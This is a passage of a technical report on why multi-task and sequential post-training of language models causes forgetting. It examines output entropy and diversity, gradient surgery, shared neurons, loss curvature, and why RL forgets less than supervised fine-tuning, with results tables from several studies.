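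The entropy explanation also doesn't predict the largest entry in the backward transfer matrix, the harm that question answering did to writing. Question answering has a verifiable reward, which should lower entropy and so improve writing if anything. It may have raised entropy instead, and Li and colleagues do not discuss its effect separately. But the temperature experiment suggests otherwise, since writing scored slightly higher after the hotter question-answering run (66.7 against 63.0). The explanation also doesn't account for the difference between two sequences in which the same three tasks preceded writing in different orders. Writing scored 84.2 in one and 79 in the other, though the three tasks' combined effect on entropy should have been similar.

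A pure change of temperature divides every token's score by the same number, which leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged. A model tested at a temperature of zero would therefore write the same text before and after the change. It can do worse on such a test only if training changes which tokens it prefers. Temperature could still matter during training, when the model samples answers, and this is one reason to think that entropy has more to do with rigidity than with forgetting.

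Entropy is also a poor predictor of scores in general. In Jin and colleagues' mathematics-only runs, higher entropy correlated with lower scores on code (−0.89) and higher scores on instruction following (+0.63). On the mathematics tests, the correlation was mostly weak.

### Lost variety, which a judge cannot see

A judge that reads one story at a time may miss the damage that low entropy would do to writing. If a model used to write ten different stories from one prompt and now writes the same good story ten times, each story would still win its comparison. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that, in RL generally, no metric that scores single outputs can detect a collapse onto a few good ones. Detecting it requires sampling several answers to the same prompt and measuring how much they differ. Writing could therefore be fragile in a way that none of the scores in the sequential experiments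 would show.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the variety of outputs across the released checkpoints of Olmo 3, a family of open models with seven billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and used sentence embeddings (numerical representations of text) to calculate how much the answers differed in meaning. Two versions, *Think* and *Instruct*, went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimisation (training to favour the better answer of a pair), then RL with verifiable rewards. *Think* was trained on long reasoning from two other models, and *Instruct* on a wider range of sources. A third group, *RL-Zero*, went straight from the base model to RL on one domain, such as mathematics, code or instruction following.

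The table shows the change in variety at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | one stage | 93% |

On story prompts, both full versions lost about 63% of the base model's variety, and the estimated number of distinct stories among the 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Yet a judge preferred the full versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models had about as much story variety as the base model and won about half of their comparisons with it.

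This is evidence against the idea that RL on mathematics or code makes all stories alike. However, those models started from a base model, so they had no trained writing skill to lose. A model first trained to write with a judge reward and then trained on mathematics might behave differently. Among the RL-Zero models, training on code reduced variety the most and training on instruction following the least, leaving on average 88% after code and 99% after instruction following. The kind of verifiable reward therefore seems to matter, but the differences are small compared with the losses from supervised fine-tuning.

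Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, found similar timing in a larger Olmo model with 32 billion parameters. They gave four checkpoints the openings of published stories, mostly from *The New Yorker*, and compared the continuations with what the human authors had written. Relative to the human originals, the variation in writing style from story to story was 6.0 for the base model, 0.84 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.49 after preference optimisation and 0.52 after RL. After preference optimisation, the model's stories moved from topic to topic 22% less unevenly than the human ones, and this did not change during RL.

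This model's RL stage used verifiable rewards and followed training that included open-ended text, so it resembles a structured stage after an open-ended one. It barely changed the variety of the stories, though there may have been little variety left to lose by then. The team does not claim to know which part of the training data caused the earlier losses, and they did not ask readers whether the later stories felt flatter.

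Other papers describe RL as the main cause of lower entropy. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) argues that training for the highest expected reward concentrates a model on a few high-scoring answers, and *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) says the same of any single numerical reward. This seems to contradict the finding that chat and writing training raise entropy. Part of the explanation may be that token entropy is different from variety of meaning. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests on story prompts, the variety of wording in the Think model rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A model can vary its wording and still tell the same story each time. Jin and colleagues found a close link between entropy and variety (a correlation of 0.88), but they measured overlap in wording, on answers to mathematics problems.

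Higher entropy after writing training or lower entropy after mathematics training therefore does not prove that the model's writing has become more or less varied. Karouzos and colleagues also cite a finding that raising the sampling temperature does not restore the variety that training removed. It should restore that variety if the loss were only a matter of temperature.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) takes a more direct approach by rewarding groups of stories instead of single ones, because variety exists only across several answers. Measuring the variety among many stories per prompt, after the writing stage and again after the mathematics stage, would settle the question for sequential training. None of the sequential experiments with a writing stage reports this measurement.

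## Conflicting gradients and shared neurons

Output entropy is one explanation for why some tasks are forgotten more than others. Another is that training on a later task may undo weight changes that an earlier task depends on. Researchers have looked for these conflicts across the whole model, in its separate parts and in single neurons. The finer measurements reveal conflicts that the whole-model ones miss.

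### When two gradients pull against each other

A task's gradient is the weight change that would improve its score fastest, written as one number for each weight. To see whether two tasks agree, researchers compute the cosine similarity of their gradients g and h:

cosine = (g · h) ÷ (‖g‖ × ‖h‖)

The dot product g · h multiplies the two numbers for each weight and adds up the results, and ‖g‖ is the length of g. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. After a small step along the mathematics gradient,

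change in chat score ≈ step size × (mathematics gradient · chat gradient)

A negative dot product therefore means that training on mathematics lowers the chat score. A sequential mathematics stage includes no chat data to restore it.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with a mathematics gradient of (1, 0) and a chat gradient of (−1, 1). The dot product is −1 and the cosine is −0.71. A technique called gradient surgery, which is older than its use on language models, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

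projected g = g − (g · h ÷ ‖h‖²) × h

For mathematics this gives (1, 0) + 0.5 × (−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5), and for chat it gives (−1, 1) + 1 × (1, 0) = (0, 1). Each projected gradient is perpendicular to the other task's original gradient, so a small step along it barely changes the other task's score. Adding the original gradients, as plain mixing does, gives (0, 1), which improves chat by 1 per unit of step size and doesn't improve mathematics. Adding the projected gradients gives (0.5, 1.5), which improves chat by 1 and mathematics by 0.5.

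Part of that gain comes from the longer step, since (0.5, 1.5) has a length of 1.58. If both steps had length 1, surgery would improve mathematics by 0.32 and chat by only 0.63, so it would give up some progress in chat to make progress in mathematics.

Gradient surgery requires the gradients of both tasks at every step, so it suits mixed training. In sequential training, a developer would have to keep some of the earlier task's data, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato did with their image classifiers.

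### Projecting module by module

Cai and colleagues compared chat and mathematics gradients while training Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture of the two tasks. The gradients often conflicted, and they differed in length. On Qwen, conflict varied widely between modules, the separate blocks of weights in each layer. The main types are attention, which moves information between tokens, and MLP, which processes each token's representation separately. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between them, has far fewer weights.

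The sign of a whole-model cosine depends on the sum of the modules' dot products, so it can differ from the sign in an individual module. If the dot product is −2 in one module and +3 in another, the total is positive and whole-model surgery leaves the conflict in place. If the dot products are −3 and +1, the total is negative and surgery changes the gradients in both modules, although only one has a conflict. Cai and colleagues therefore project each module's gradients separately, a method they call Modular Gradient Surgery.

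Compared with plain mixing, the method raised the average score over 11 tests from 25.9 to 30.2 on Llama and from 40.4 to 44.9 on Qwen. About two thirds of the Qwen gain came from one test, AlpacaEval 2, which rose from 26.2 to 59.3. Scores on that test varied widely across all the team's Qwen runs, so this single result is weak evidence. Mathematics scores changed little, rising from 58.9 to 60.0 on Qwen and falling from 34.1 to 33.5 on Llama.

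Performing the surgery module by module added little. Whole-model surgery averaged 30.1 on Llama and 44.2 on Qwen, within a point of the modular version. The gap was larger when instruction following was added as a third task. On Llama, plain mixing then averaged 27.3, whole-model surgery 30.3 and modular surgery 32.6. On Qwen, whole-model surgery (43.0) did worse than plain mixing (44.6), and modular surgery (45.0) did only slightly better.

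The team also applied surgery to only some modules. Leaving out any one module type lowered the chat score, and leaving out attention or layer normalisation also lowered the mathematics score. Layer normalisation mattered most, although it has few weights. When the team applied surgery only to the 1% of modules with the longest gradients, the chat score improved, but the mathematics score ended only slightly above the untrained model's. Cai and colleagues conclude that chat depends heavily on a few modules with large gradients, while mathematics needs many modules to change in a coordinated way.

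This is indirect evidence about where each skill resides, because all the modules still trained on both tasks and only the surgery was restricted. It is also unclear why surgery on a few modules did so much worse on mathematics, since plain mixing, with no surgery, scored within about a point of full modular surgery.

### How well the gains hold up

Two other teams have compared modular surgery with plain mixing. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony in Diversity*, trained models on mathematics, code, science, tool use and safety, and averaged three training runs for each method. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Step, One Lead*, used mathematics, code, instruction following and chat. The table shows average scores out of 100. Each team used its own tests, so only the changes are comparable.

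| Team | Model | Plain mixing | Modular surgery | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9 | 30.2 | +4.3 |
| Cai and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.4 | 44.9 | +4.5 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 48.7 | 49.8 | +1.1 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 51.4 | 52.6 | +1.2 |
| Yu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.2 | 42.8 | +2.6 |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 31.9 | 31.7 | −0.2 |
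| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 43.0 | 45.6 | +2.6 |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 35.1 | 32.7 | −2.4 |

Gradient surgery probably helps a little on average, but less than the original paper found. The gains on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B are about the size of the spread between training runs. The drop on Qwen3-8B-Base came from code, where the score fell from 21.2 to 8.8. On that model, a small penalty for drifting from the starting model did better than either method, with an average of 37.0.

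Surgery corrects the direction of gradients rather than their length, so it does little about one task's gradient being much longer than another's. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, trained models on four checkable tasks in equal proportions. The code gradient was up to 3.9 times as long as the mathematics gradient (15 times in squared length), yet code had among the smallest improvements in reward. Drawing more training examples from the tasks with longer gradients lowered the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 62.0 to 60.5. The update from a mixed batch can therefore be determined mostly by a task that is learning little. A sequential stage avoids this problem, since only one task supplies the gradient.

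### A damaged skill with no visible conflict

Qwen3-4B-Thinking lost 6.6 points on mathematics during the question-answering stage, but conflicting gradients don't explain the drop. When Ding and colleagues trained the same starting model on all four tasks at once, the cosine similarity between the whole-model gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed near zero throughout. The gradients consistently conflicted in some attention and MLP modules and consistently agreed in others, but even there the cosines were small.

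Surgery can do little in that situation. It removes a component whose length is the gradient's length times the absolute value of the cosine. In the two-weight example, that component was 71% as long as the gradient, but at a cosine of −0.05 it would be only 5% as long.

Near-zero cosines are normal for vectors this large, since two random directions in a space of four billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1 ÷ √(4 billion), or 0.00002. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) derives another reason, specific to GRPO, from the way it scores answers. In the first section's arithmetic example, the four answers had advantages of +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, which add up to zero. Any component that all four answers' gradients share therefore cancels out, and the update keeps only what distinguishes good answers from bad ones. If two tasks overlap mainly in the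 shared part, their updates end up nearly perpendicular. Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, science, coding and logic, but on no open-ended task, and found an average cosine of about 0.00001 between the resulting weight changes.

Large effects can occur even when the cosine between gradients is near zero. Yu and colleagues point out that the total dot product between one prompt's gradient and those of other prompts may be near zero because all the individual effects are weak, or because strong helpful and harmful effects cancel. When they trained on a mix of five domains, the helpful and harmful parts were both sizeable, but the total stayed near zero. Lin and colleagues saw similar cancellation between modules in one layer of Qwen3-4B.

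Lin and colleagues also tested whether the cosine predicts damage. In each of 32 trials, they gave Qwen3-4B one update on mathematics and then one on chat, and measured the damage on two other mathematics prompts. The rank correlation between the damage and the cosine of the two tasks' gradients was only −0.19 over all the weights they examined and −0.22 module by module. How far the chat update raised the probabilities of tokens that the mathematics update had just lowered was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.40.

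With only 32 trials, a correlation of 0.2 is hard to tell from zero. The 95% interval for the 0.40 correlation runs from 0.05 to 0.69, so the difference between the predictors is also uncertain. The reversal measure has the advantage of using the model's outputs after the damaging update, so it may describe the damage more than explain it. Even so, nothing in the experiment suggests that a developer could forecast forgetting from the cosine alone.

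### From changed weights to active neurons

Ding and colleagues next looked for where the damage to mathematics occurred by comparing each single-task model with the starting model. Between 77% and 89% of the weights had changed by less than 0.0000001 and by less than 0.1% of their size. In sequential training, each of the last three stages changed 84% to 88% of the weights by less than 0.0000001, and 73% were still below that threshold after all four stages. Forgetting in this model did not require large changes to most of its weights.

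The tasks might still have changed the same few weights. To check, the team treated each hidden unit of an MLP module as a neuron, together with the weights that feed into it and out of it. For each task and layer, they listed the 10% of neurons that had changed most. They then compared the lists for each pair of tasks:

overlap = neurons on both lists ÷ neurons on at least one list

The average overlap was below 0.19 for every pair of tasks, so the tasks mostly changed different neurons. But a neuron can be important to a task that never changed it, so the team repeated the comparison with the 10% of neurons that were most active during each task. This overlap was much higher, especially among mathematics, code and question answering.

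The overlap figures are easier to judge when converted to the share of one list that also appears on the other. The conversion below is approximate because the published figures are averages over layers.

| Lists compared | Overlap | Share of each list in common |
|---|---|---|
| Two random lists | 0.05 | 10% |
| Most-changed neurons, any two tasks | Below 0.19 | Below 32% |
| Most-active neurons, writing and any other task | 0.263 to 0.296 | 42% to 46% |
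| Most-active neurons, mathematics and question answering | 0.515 | 68% |

At its highest, the overlap in changed neurons is more than three times what chance would give, though Ding and colleagues call it weak. Of the neurons that two tasks both changed heavily, 97% were also among the most active for both tasks. So training on one task directly alters a small set of neurons that the other task uses, which could help or hurt the other task.

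According to the team, the effect of sharing neurons depends on the direction of the changes. Code and mathematics training moved the neurons that both changed heavily in broadly similar directions throughout the network, which fits the finding that training on code alone raised the mathematics score. For mathematics and question answering, the changes opposed each other in layers 3 to 6 and agreed in layers 14 to 21.

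Direction alone cannot explain the forgetting, however. The team measured these directions on models that had each trained on one task from the same starting point. Question-answering training from that starting point greatly improved mathematics, and it caused a large loss only after a mathematics stage, so the same pair of directions accompanies both outcomes.

### Steep and flat directions

To explain how a small weight change can do serious damage, Ding and colleagues use curvature, which the section on supervised fine-tuning introduced through the sharpness of minima. Suppose that training on task A has finished and that training on task B then moves the weights by a displacement δ. The change in A's loss is

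change in A's loss = g · δ + ½ × ‖δ‖² × κ

Here g is the gradient of A's loss where A's training ended, and κ is the average curvature of A's loss along the path from the old weights to the new ones.

The formula comes from following the loss along that straight path. If the slope never changed, the loss would change by g · δ in total. Where the loss curves upward, the slope increases, which raises the loss over the rest of the path. Curvature near the start therefore has more effect than curvature near the end. At a fraction s of the way along, curvature has weight 1 − s, and these weights average ½, which gives the factor of ½ in the formula. The formula is exact for any smooth loss, provided that κ averages the curvature with those weights.

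For example, suppose training on A has reached a minimum, so its gradient g is zero. The curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. A step of length 0.1 raises A's loss by ½ × 0.01 × 100 = 0.5 in the steep direction and by ½ × 0.01 × 1 = 0.005 in the flat one. Both steps have a dot product of zero with A's gradient, so comparing gradients at that point cannot distinguish the harmful step from the nearly harmless one.

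The first term matters more when A's training is unfinished. If the loss in the flat direction is still falling with a slope of −1, the same step changes it by −0.1 + 0.005, a clear improvement. This could explain why question answering helped mathematics before the mathematics stage, when the slope was still large, and harmed it afterwards, when mostly curvature remained. Neither team has measured the two terms separately, so this is only a plausible explanation.

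### Measured curvature

Ding and colleagues checked whether question-answering training had moved the model in a direction where the mathematics loss rises steeply. Using criteria described below, they selected the neurons and attention weights where the two tasks were most likely to conflict, and took the part of the question-answering update that changed them. They measured the curvature of the mathematics loss in that direction and in two random directions. One random direction used the same number of neurons and attention weights in each layer as the selected set, and the other matched only the total number. The table gives the results in thousandths at four points during question-answering training.

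| Updates on question answering | Selected direction | Random, matched by layer | Random, matched in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 150 | 17.2 | 13.4 | 7.8 |
| 300 (the model the team kept) | −8.7 | 7.5 | 4.4 |
| 450 | −4.3 | −1.0 | −0.7 |

At the start, the selected direction was 4.5 times as steep as the first random direction and 7.4 times as steep as the second. These ratios depend somewhat on how far the probe moves the weights. Moving them a smaller distance halved the measured curvature and gave ratios of 4.0 and 5.1.

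The advantage had shrunk to 1.3 and 2.2 by update 150, and by update 300 the curvature in the selected direction was negative, meaning that the loss bends downward. The picture of a model climbing out of a steep valley therefore holds only early in training. The formula requires the average curvature over the straight path between the two models, which the team did not measure.

The measured curvature also implies only a small rise in loss. The selected part of the update has a squared length of 0.0577, so the formula gives a rise of ½ × 0.0577 × 0.0032, or about 0.0001, with the starting curvature and 0.0005 with the higher value from update 150. GRPO's training loss doesn't convert neatly into test accuracy, so these numbers don't rule out curvature as the cause, but nobody has yet connected the measured curvature to the lost 6.6 points.

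Curvature tracked forgetting closely in Ung and colleagues' supervised experiments, but when Lin and colleagues used a curvature estimate to predict which tokens would rebound after the next update, it did no better than chance. It scored 0.498, where 0.5 is guessing, while a simple record of which tokens the previous update had lowered scored 0.567. When they computed the estimate from the optimiser's actual weight change instead of the raw gradient, it scored 0.549, close to the simple record's 0.557 on the same trials. Their main test covered only the last layer and the output weights, about 2.5% of the model, so it would have missed curvature in the early layers.

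*Boosting Multi-Domain Reasoning of LLMs via Curvature-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) introduces a training method, inspired by Newton's method, that uses curvature to choose better steps. It beat plain mixing by between 0.2 and 2.3 points in the comparisons by Yu and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues, but scored 0.3 points lower in Ding and colleagues' own comparison. This is about as good as modular surgery, and neither method removes most of the interference.

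### Undoing part of an update

The most direct evidence that the damage is partly local comes from an experiment with no further training. After the model's question-answering stage, Ding and colleagues reset some of its neurons to their weights from just before that stage. If the damage was in those neurons, the mathematics score should recover while question answering keeps its gains.

They chose MLP neurons by multiplying three numbers: how active the neuron was on both tasks, how much question-answering training had changed it, and how far that change opposed the one from mathematics training. For the larger test they also included attention weights, which they chose only by the size and direction of the change. The percentages in the table are the share of units they returned to their earlier weights.

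| Units returned | Mathematics | Share of the loss recovered | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.90 | 0% | 0 |
| 1.3%, random | 59.49 | −6.3% | +0.01 |
| 1.3%, all three criteria | 61.25 | 20.4% | −0.06 |
| 1.3%, ignoring activity | 61.11 | 18.3% | +0.04 |
| 1.3%, ignoring size of change | 60.55 | 9.9% | −0.05 |
| 1.3%, ignoring direction | 60.53 | 9.6% | +0.04 |
| 9.8%, including attention | 63.68 | 57.4% | −0.13 |
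| All | 66.49 | 100% | −1.81 |

Restoring 9.8% of the units recovered 57.4% of the lost mathematics performance and reduced the 1.81-point gain in question answering by only 0.13 points. The two effects of the training were therefore at least partly separable, which suggests that the model had not traded one skill for the other everywhere. But the team tested randomly chosen units only at the 1.3% budget, so it is unclear how much of the recovery depended on choosing the right units.

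The smaller tests are less informative about which criterion matters. Dropping the activity criterion lowered the mathematics score by only 0.14 points, while returning random neurons changed it by 0.41 points. Choosing neurons by activity alone recovered 20.4%, the same as the full method, when the team kept the full method's allocation of neurons to layers, but only 16.6% when activity also determined the allocation. Quite different sets of neurons seem to work nearly as well if they come from the right layers. With the direction criterion included, most of those layers were near the input or the output.

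### Why writing should be the least exposed

If training on one task damages another through the neurons they share, writing should be the least affected of the four tasks, because it shares fewer of its most active neurons with mathematics, code and question answering than those three share with one another. This prediction contradicts the usual claim that open-ended tasks are fragile. Ding and colleagues' scores mostly fit the prediction, since writing lost about a point or less whenever the model trained on another task.

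Neuron overlap is weaker as a general explanation of forgetting because it is the same in both directions, yet training on question answering harmed mathematics far more than training on mathematics harmed question answering. Something specific to each task, such as curvature, must account for the difference, but the team measured curvature only for mathematics. If the writing loss were very steep around the neurons that writing shares with another task, training on that task could still damage writing, and an overlap of 42% to 46% is large enough to allow this.

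General chat includes requests for information and code, so it may share more neurons with the structured tasks than creative writing does. Cai and colleagues' ablation also points to a possible weakness, since a skill that depends on a few modules could suffer badly if later training changed them, as seems to happen with refusals. Either possibility would help explain why chat lost more than creative writing in most of the sequential experiments, but no one has measured neuron overlap for chat.

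The evidence for shared neurons also comes from only one model. Ding and colleagues' neuron, curvature and rollback measurements come from single training runs of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and Phi-4-mini-reasoning lost too little performance to test any account of where the damage lies. Llama-3.1-8B would be a better test because its chat score fell by 29 points after mathematics training. If the neuron account is right, chat and mathematics should share many active neurons in that model, and returning a small fraction of them to their earlier weights should recover much of the lost chat score.

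## Why reinforcement learning usually forgets less than supervised fine-tuning

In the earlier sequences on two related Qwen models, a question-answering stage right after mathematics did about four times as much damage under supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as under RL. Those experiments differed in many ways besides the training method, but teams that compared the methods directly found a similar gap. Most explanations start from the source of the training answers. RL trains a model on answers it already gives some of the time, whereas SFT usually trains it on answers that a person or another model wrote.

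### One prompt and three answers

Suppose a model answers an arithmetic question incorrectly 50% of the time, correctly in its usual style 45% of the time, and correctly in an unfamiliar style 5% of the time. A developer wants it to answer correctly every time.

| Answer | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Right, usual style | 45% | 90% | 0% |
| Right, unfamiliar style | 5% | 10% | 100% |

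In the ideal case, RL with a correctness reward removes the wrong answer and keeps the other two in their original nine-to-one ratio. The SFT column assumes that the training answers came from another model that always writes in the unfamiliar style. Both methods reach perfect accuracy, but SFT also removes the familiar style, which was harmless.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

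KL(P‖Q) = average of log(P ÷ Q), over answers drawn from P

With the new model as P and the old one as Q, RL has moved the model by log 2, or 0.69 nats, and SFT by log 20, or 3.00 nats. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that a model that is always right must be at least 0.69 nats from the old one, so keeping only the right answers from a model's own output moves it as little as possible. The paper also proves that RL ends up at the nearest solution if the model can represent every blend of any two distributions it can represent. Neural networks don't generally meet that condition, so the theorem suggests what RL tends to do but doesn't guarantee it.

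### The two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions being compared. Lambert explains that the order determines which one supplies the samples. SFT minimises KL(target‖model), with samples from the target. The loss is large wherever the training data contain an answer to which the model assigns low probability, so the model has to spread its probability to cover all the answers in the data. RL minimises KL(model‖target), with samples from the model. A target answer that the model never gives doesn't affect the loss, so training doesn't move the model towards it.

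*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact target for RL with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It is the starting model's distribution, with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward ÷ β) and the results rescaled to add up to 1, where β is the strength of the penalty. The paper's β of 0.05 multiplies the probability of right answers relative to wrong ones by about 485 million, but leaves the nine-to-one ratio between the two right answers unchanged.

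Chen and colleagues compared RL-like and SFT-like objectives using bell curves in place of a language model, and found that which one forgot less depended on the model's starting point. When the model had two curves, one on the old knowledge and one not far from the new task, the RL-like objective left the old curve largely intact, while the SFT-like one lost 0.12 of its overlap with the old knowledge. When the model was a single curve sitting on the old knowledge, the RL-like objective lost more by the time it had learned the new task, 0.70 against 0.64. The single-curve result matches the conventional expectation that RL should abandon old behaviour faster than SFT, because RL concentrates on a few good answers while SFT tries to cover everything.

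The model trained with the RL-like objective also began to forget once the new task was further from anything it already did. RL's advantage in the simulation therefore depends on starting with a model that can already produce something close to the new behaviour.

### Controlled comparisons

An SFT run can forget little because it learns little, so a fair comparison has to look at the two methods at similar levels of learning. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. For each task, they trained dozens of models with SFT and with GRPO, varying the settings, and compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six older skills, including general knowledge, instruction following and coding. As GRPO improved on the new task, scores on the older skills barely changed. When SFT reached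 similar accuracy, those scores fell, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

The best predictor of forgetting they found was the KL divergence between the starting model and the fine-tuned model on the new task's prompts, which requires no data from the old tasks. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a toy experiment, while the size of the weight changes accounted for only 34% to 58%. In the toy experiment, a small network that could already classify pictures of digits and clothes learned to classify digits as odd or even, and any label of the right parity counted as correct.

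In the toy experiment, the researchers could also calculate which correct labels were closest to the network's existing behavior. Training on those labels with SFT caused less forgetting than RL did. So, at least in this small setting, how much SFT forgets depends on the answers it trains on, not on a defect in SFT itself.

Ding and colleagues found that later stages left most weights almost unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues also saw sparse changes under RL, but traced them to bfloat16, a low-precision number format in which tiny updates are lost to rounding. With a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and the models did equally well. If Ding and colleagues also stored their weights in bfloat16, rounding could explain part of their result.

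Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own answers and lowers the probability of bad ones. To separate these two effects, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training objectives on the chemistry questions. Models trained with GRPO, or with a variant that learned only from the model's correct answers, forgot little. Models trained with ordinary SFT, or with a method that contrasted good and bad answers from outside sources, forgot more. Training on the model's current output, called on-policy data, therefore reduced forgetting whether or not the training included negative examples.

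Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion with larger models. They trained each model on one of three tasks: instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the SFT answers, and a checker removed the wrong ones. The table shows the gain on the trained task, the average loss on the other checkable tasks, and the loss in win rate on the AlpacaEval chat test. A negative loss is an improvement.

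| Model and trained task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | SFT chat loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere | GRPO chat loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.1 | 18.4 | 3.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 30.0 | 14.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 41.6 | 60.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 14.0 | 17.0 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
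| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 16.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 36.1 | 29.2 | −0.3 | 1.9 |

After SFT on Countdown, the Llama model won none of its chat comparisons and the Qwen model won 0.4%. Chat lost more than the average of the other skills in all three Qwen runs but only one of the three Llama runs, so the results don't consistently show that chat is much more fragile than checkable skills. Under GRPO, chat never lost more than 2 points.

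Removing the drift penalty changed little, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. GRPO's scoring of answers against one another doesn't explain its stability either, because REINFORCE, an older and simpler RL method, gained 11.9 points on Countdown with the Qwen model and lost nothing elsewhere. In the same setting, SFT gained 10.4 points and lost 29.2 elsewhere.

Tang and colleagues found that their SFT models lost 19 to 30 points on IFEval, while models that developers had trained further with RL had negligible losses.

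Nearly all these losses are what this report calls negative transfer, because the starting model already had the damaged skills. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting of tasks learned during fine-tuning in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained a Qwen model that reads images on seven question-answering tasks in a row. Scores on the first task, science questions, fell from 95.2 to 76.1 under SFT and from 95.6 to 93.0 under GRPO. They also trained a text-only Qwen model on school mathematics and medical exam questions. Forgetting under SFT was 10.4 points when mathematics came first and 8.7 when medicine did, compared with 1.8 and 1.2 under GRPO.

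These margins probably overstate RL's advantage somewhat. Lai and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for SFT than for RL, and GRPO learned some tasks less well, scoring 41.3 on pathology images where SFT scored 62.2. Not every RL method avoided forgetting. ReMax, which scores each answer relative to the model's single most likely answer, lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro when the test prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

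The protection also seems weaker for skills the model has only just acquired. In Chen and colleagues' runs, GRPO preserved the chat skill of a Llama model that its developer had already trained as an assistant. In the Cai experiment, a mathematics stage lowered the chat score by 29 points in a Llama model that had learned to chat in a short RL stage just before.

### A supervised baseline built from the model's own answers

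If forgetting depends on where the training answers come from, a model should forget little when trained by SFT on its own correct answers. Li and colleagues built this baseline by sampling 128 answers to each training prompt from the starting model, keeping those that passed the RL reward, and training on them for three passes.

| Test | Starting model | SFT on its own filtered answers | RL on a mix of all four tasks |
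|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55.5 | 56.3 | 54.8 |
| Question answering | 41.5 | 47.8 | 48.8 |
| Code | 29.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 |
| Writing | 74.2 | 44.2 | 83.0 |

Writing fell by 30 points while the other three scores held or rose. Even with only 20 writing prompts in MT-Bench, the drop is about four standard errors by the method used earlier in this report, so chance is an unlikely cause. It is also the largest loss of writing in any experiment discussed here. The model was trained in one round on pooled data, so no later stage caused the loss. Li and colleagues describe the filter as an accuracy reward. Stories have no such reward, and it is unclear how many entered the pool.

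The result contradicts the simplest version of the explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that filtered answers from the starting model are a sample from the always-correct distribution nearest to that model, so SFT on them should have been close to harmless. Li and colleagues call this SFT run an on-policy baseline, but it was on-policy only at the first update, because the model then kept changing while the answers stayed fixed. *TMS* (2026) likewise attributes forgetting in SFT generally to training a changing model on static supervision.

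Chen and colleagues found the same weakness on tasks with checkable answers. Llama-3.2-1B's average score on other tasks fell by 34.6 points when it trained on its own filtered answers to MMLU questions, by 28.9 points when it trained on answers from the larger model, and by 0.3 points when it trained with GRPO. Generating new answers at the start of each training pass removed most or all of the forgetting in the two Qwen models they tested.

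Fixed data are not always harmful, though. Chen and colleagues ran SFT on answers saved during an RL run, and it caused only slightly more forgetting than RL. Shenfeld and colleagues ran SFT on answers from a model already trained with RL, and it matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting. It is unclear why answers from the starting model do more harm. Answers saved during an RL run come from many successive versions of the model, which might make it easier to learn from them without forgetting, but that can't explain Shenfeld and colleagues' result, because a single trained model wrote all of their answers.

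Writing may have suffered most because its score depends on style. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows, in a simple mathematical model of classification, that training on correct answers can still cause forgetting if the model also learns their stylistic habits. A mathematics checker looks only at the final answer, so a change in style doesn't affect the score, but a judge comparing two stories scores mostly style. If this is right, SFT can damage writing even when it leaves the knowledge that writing depends on intact.

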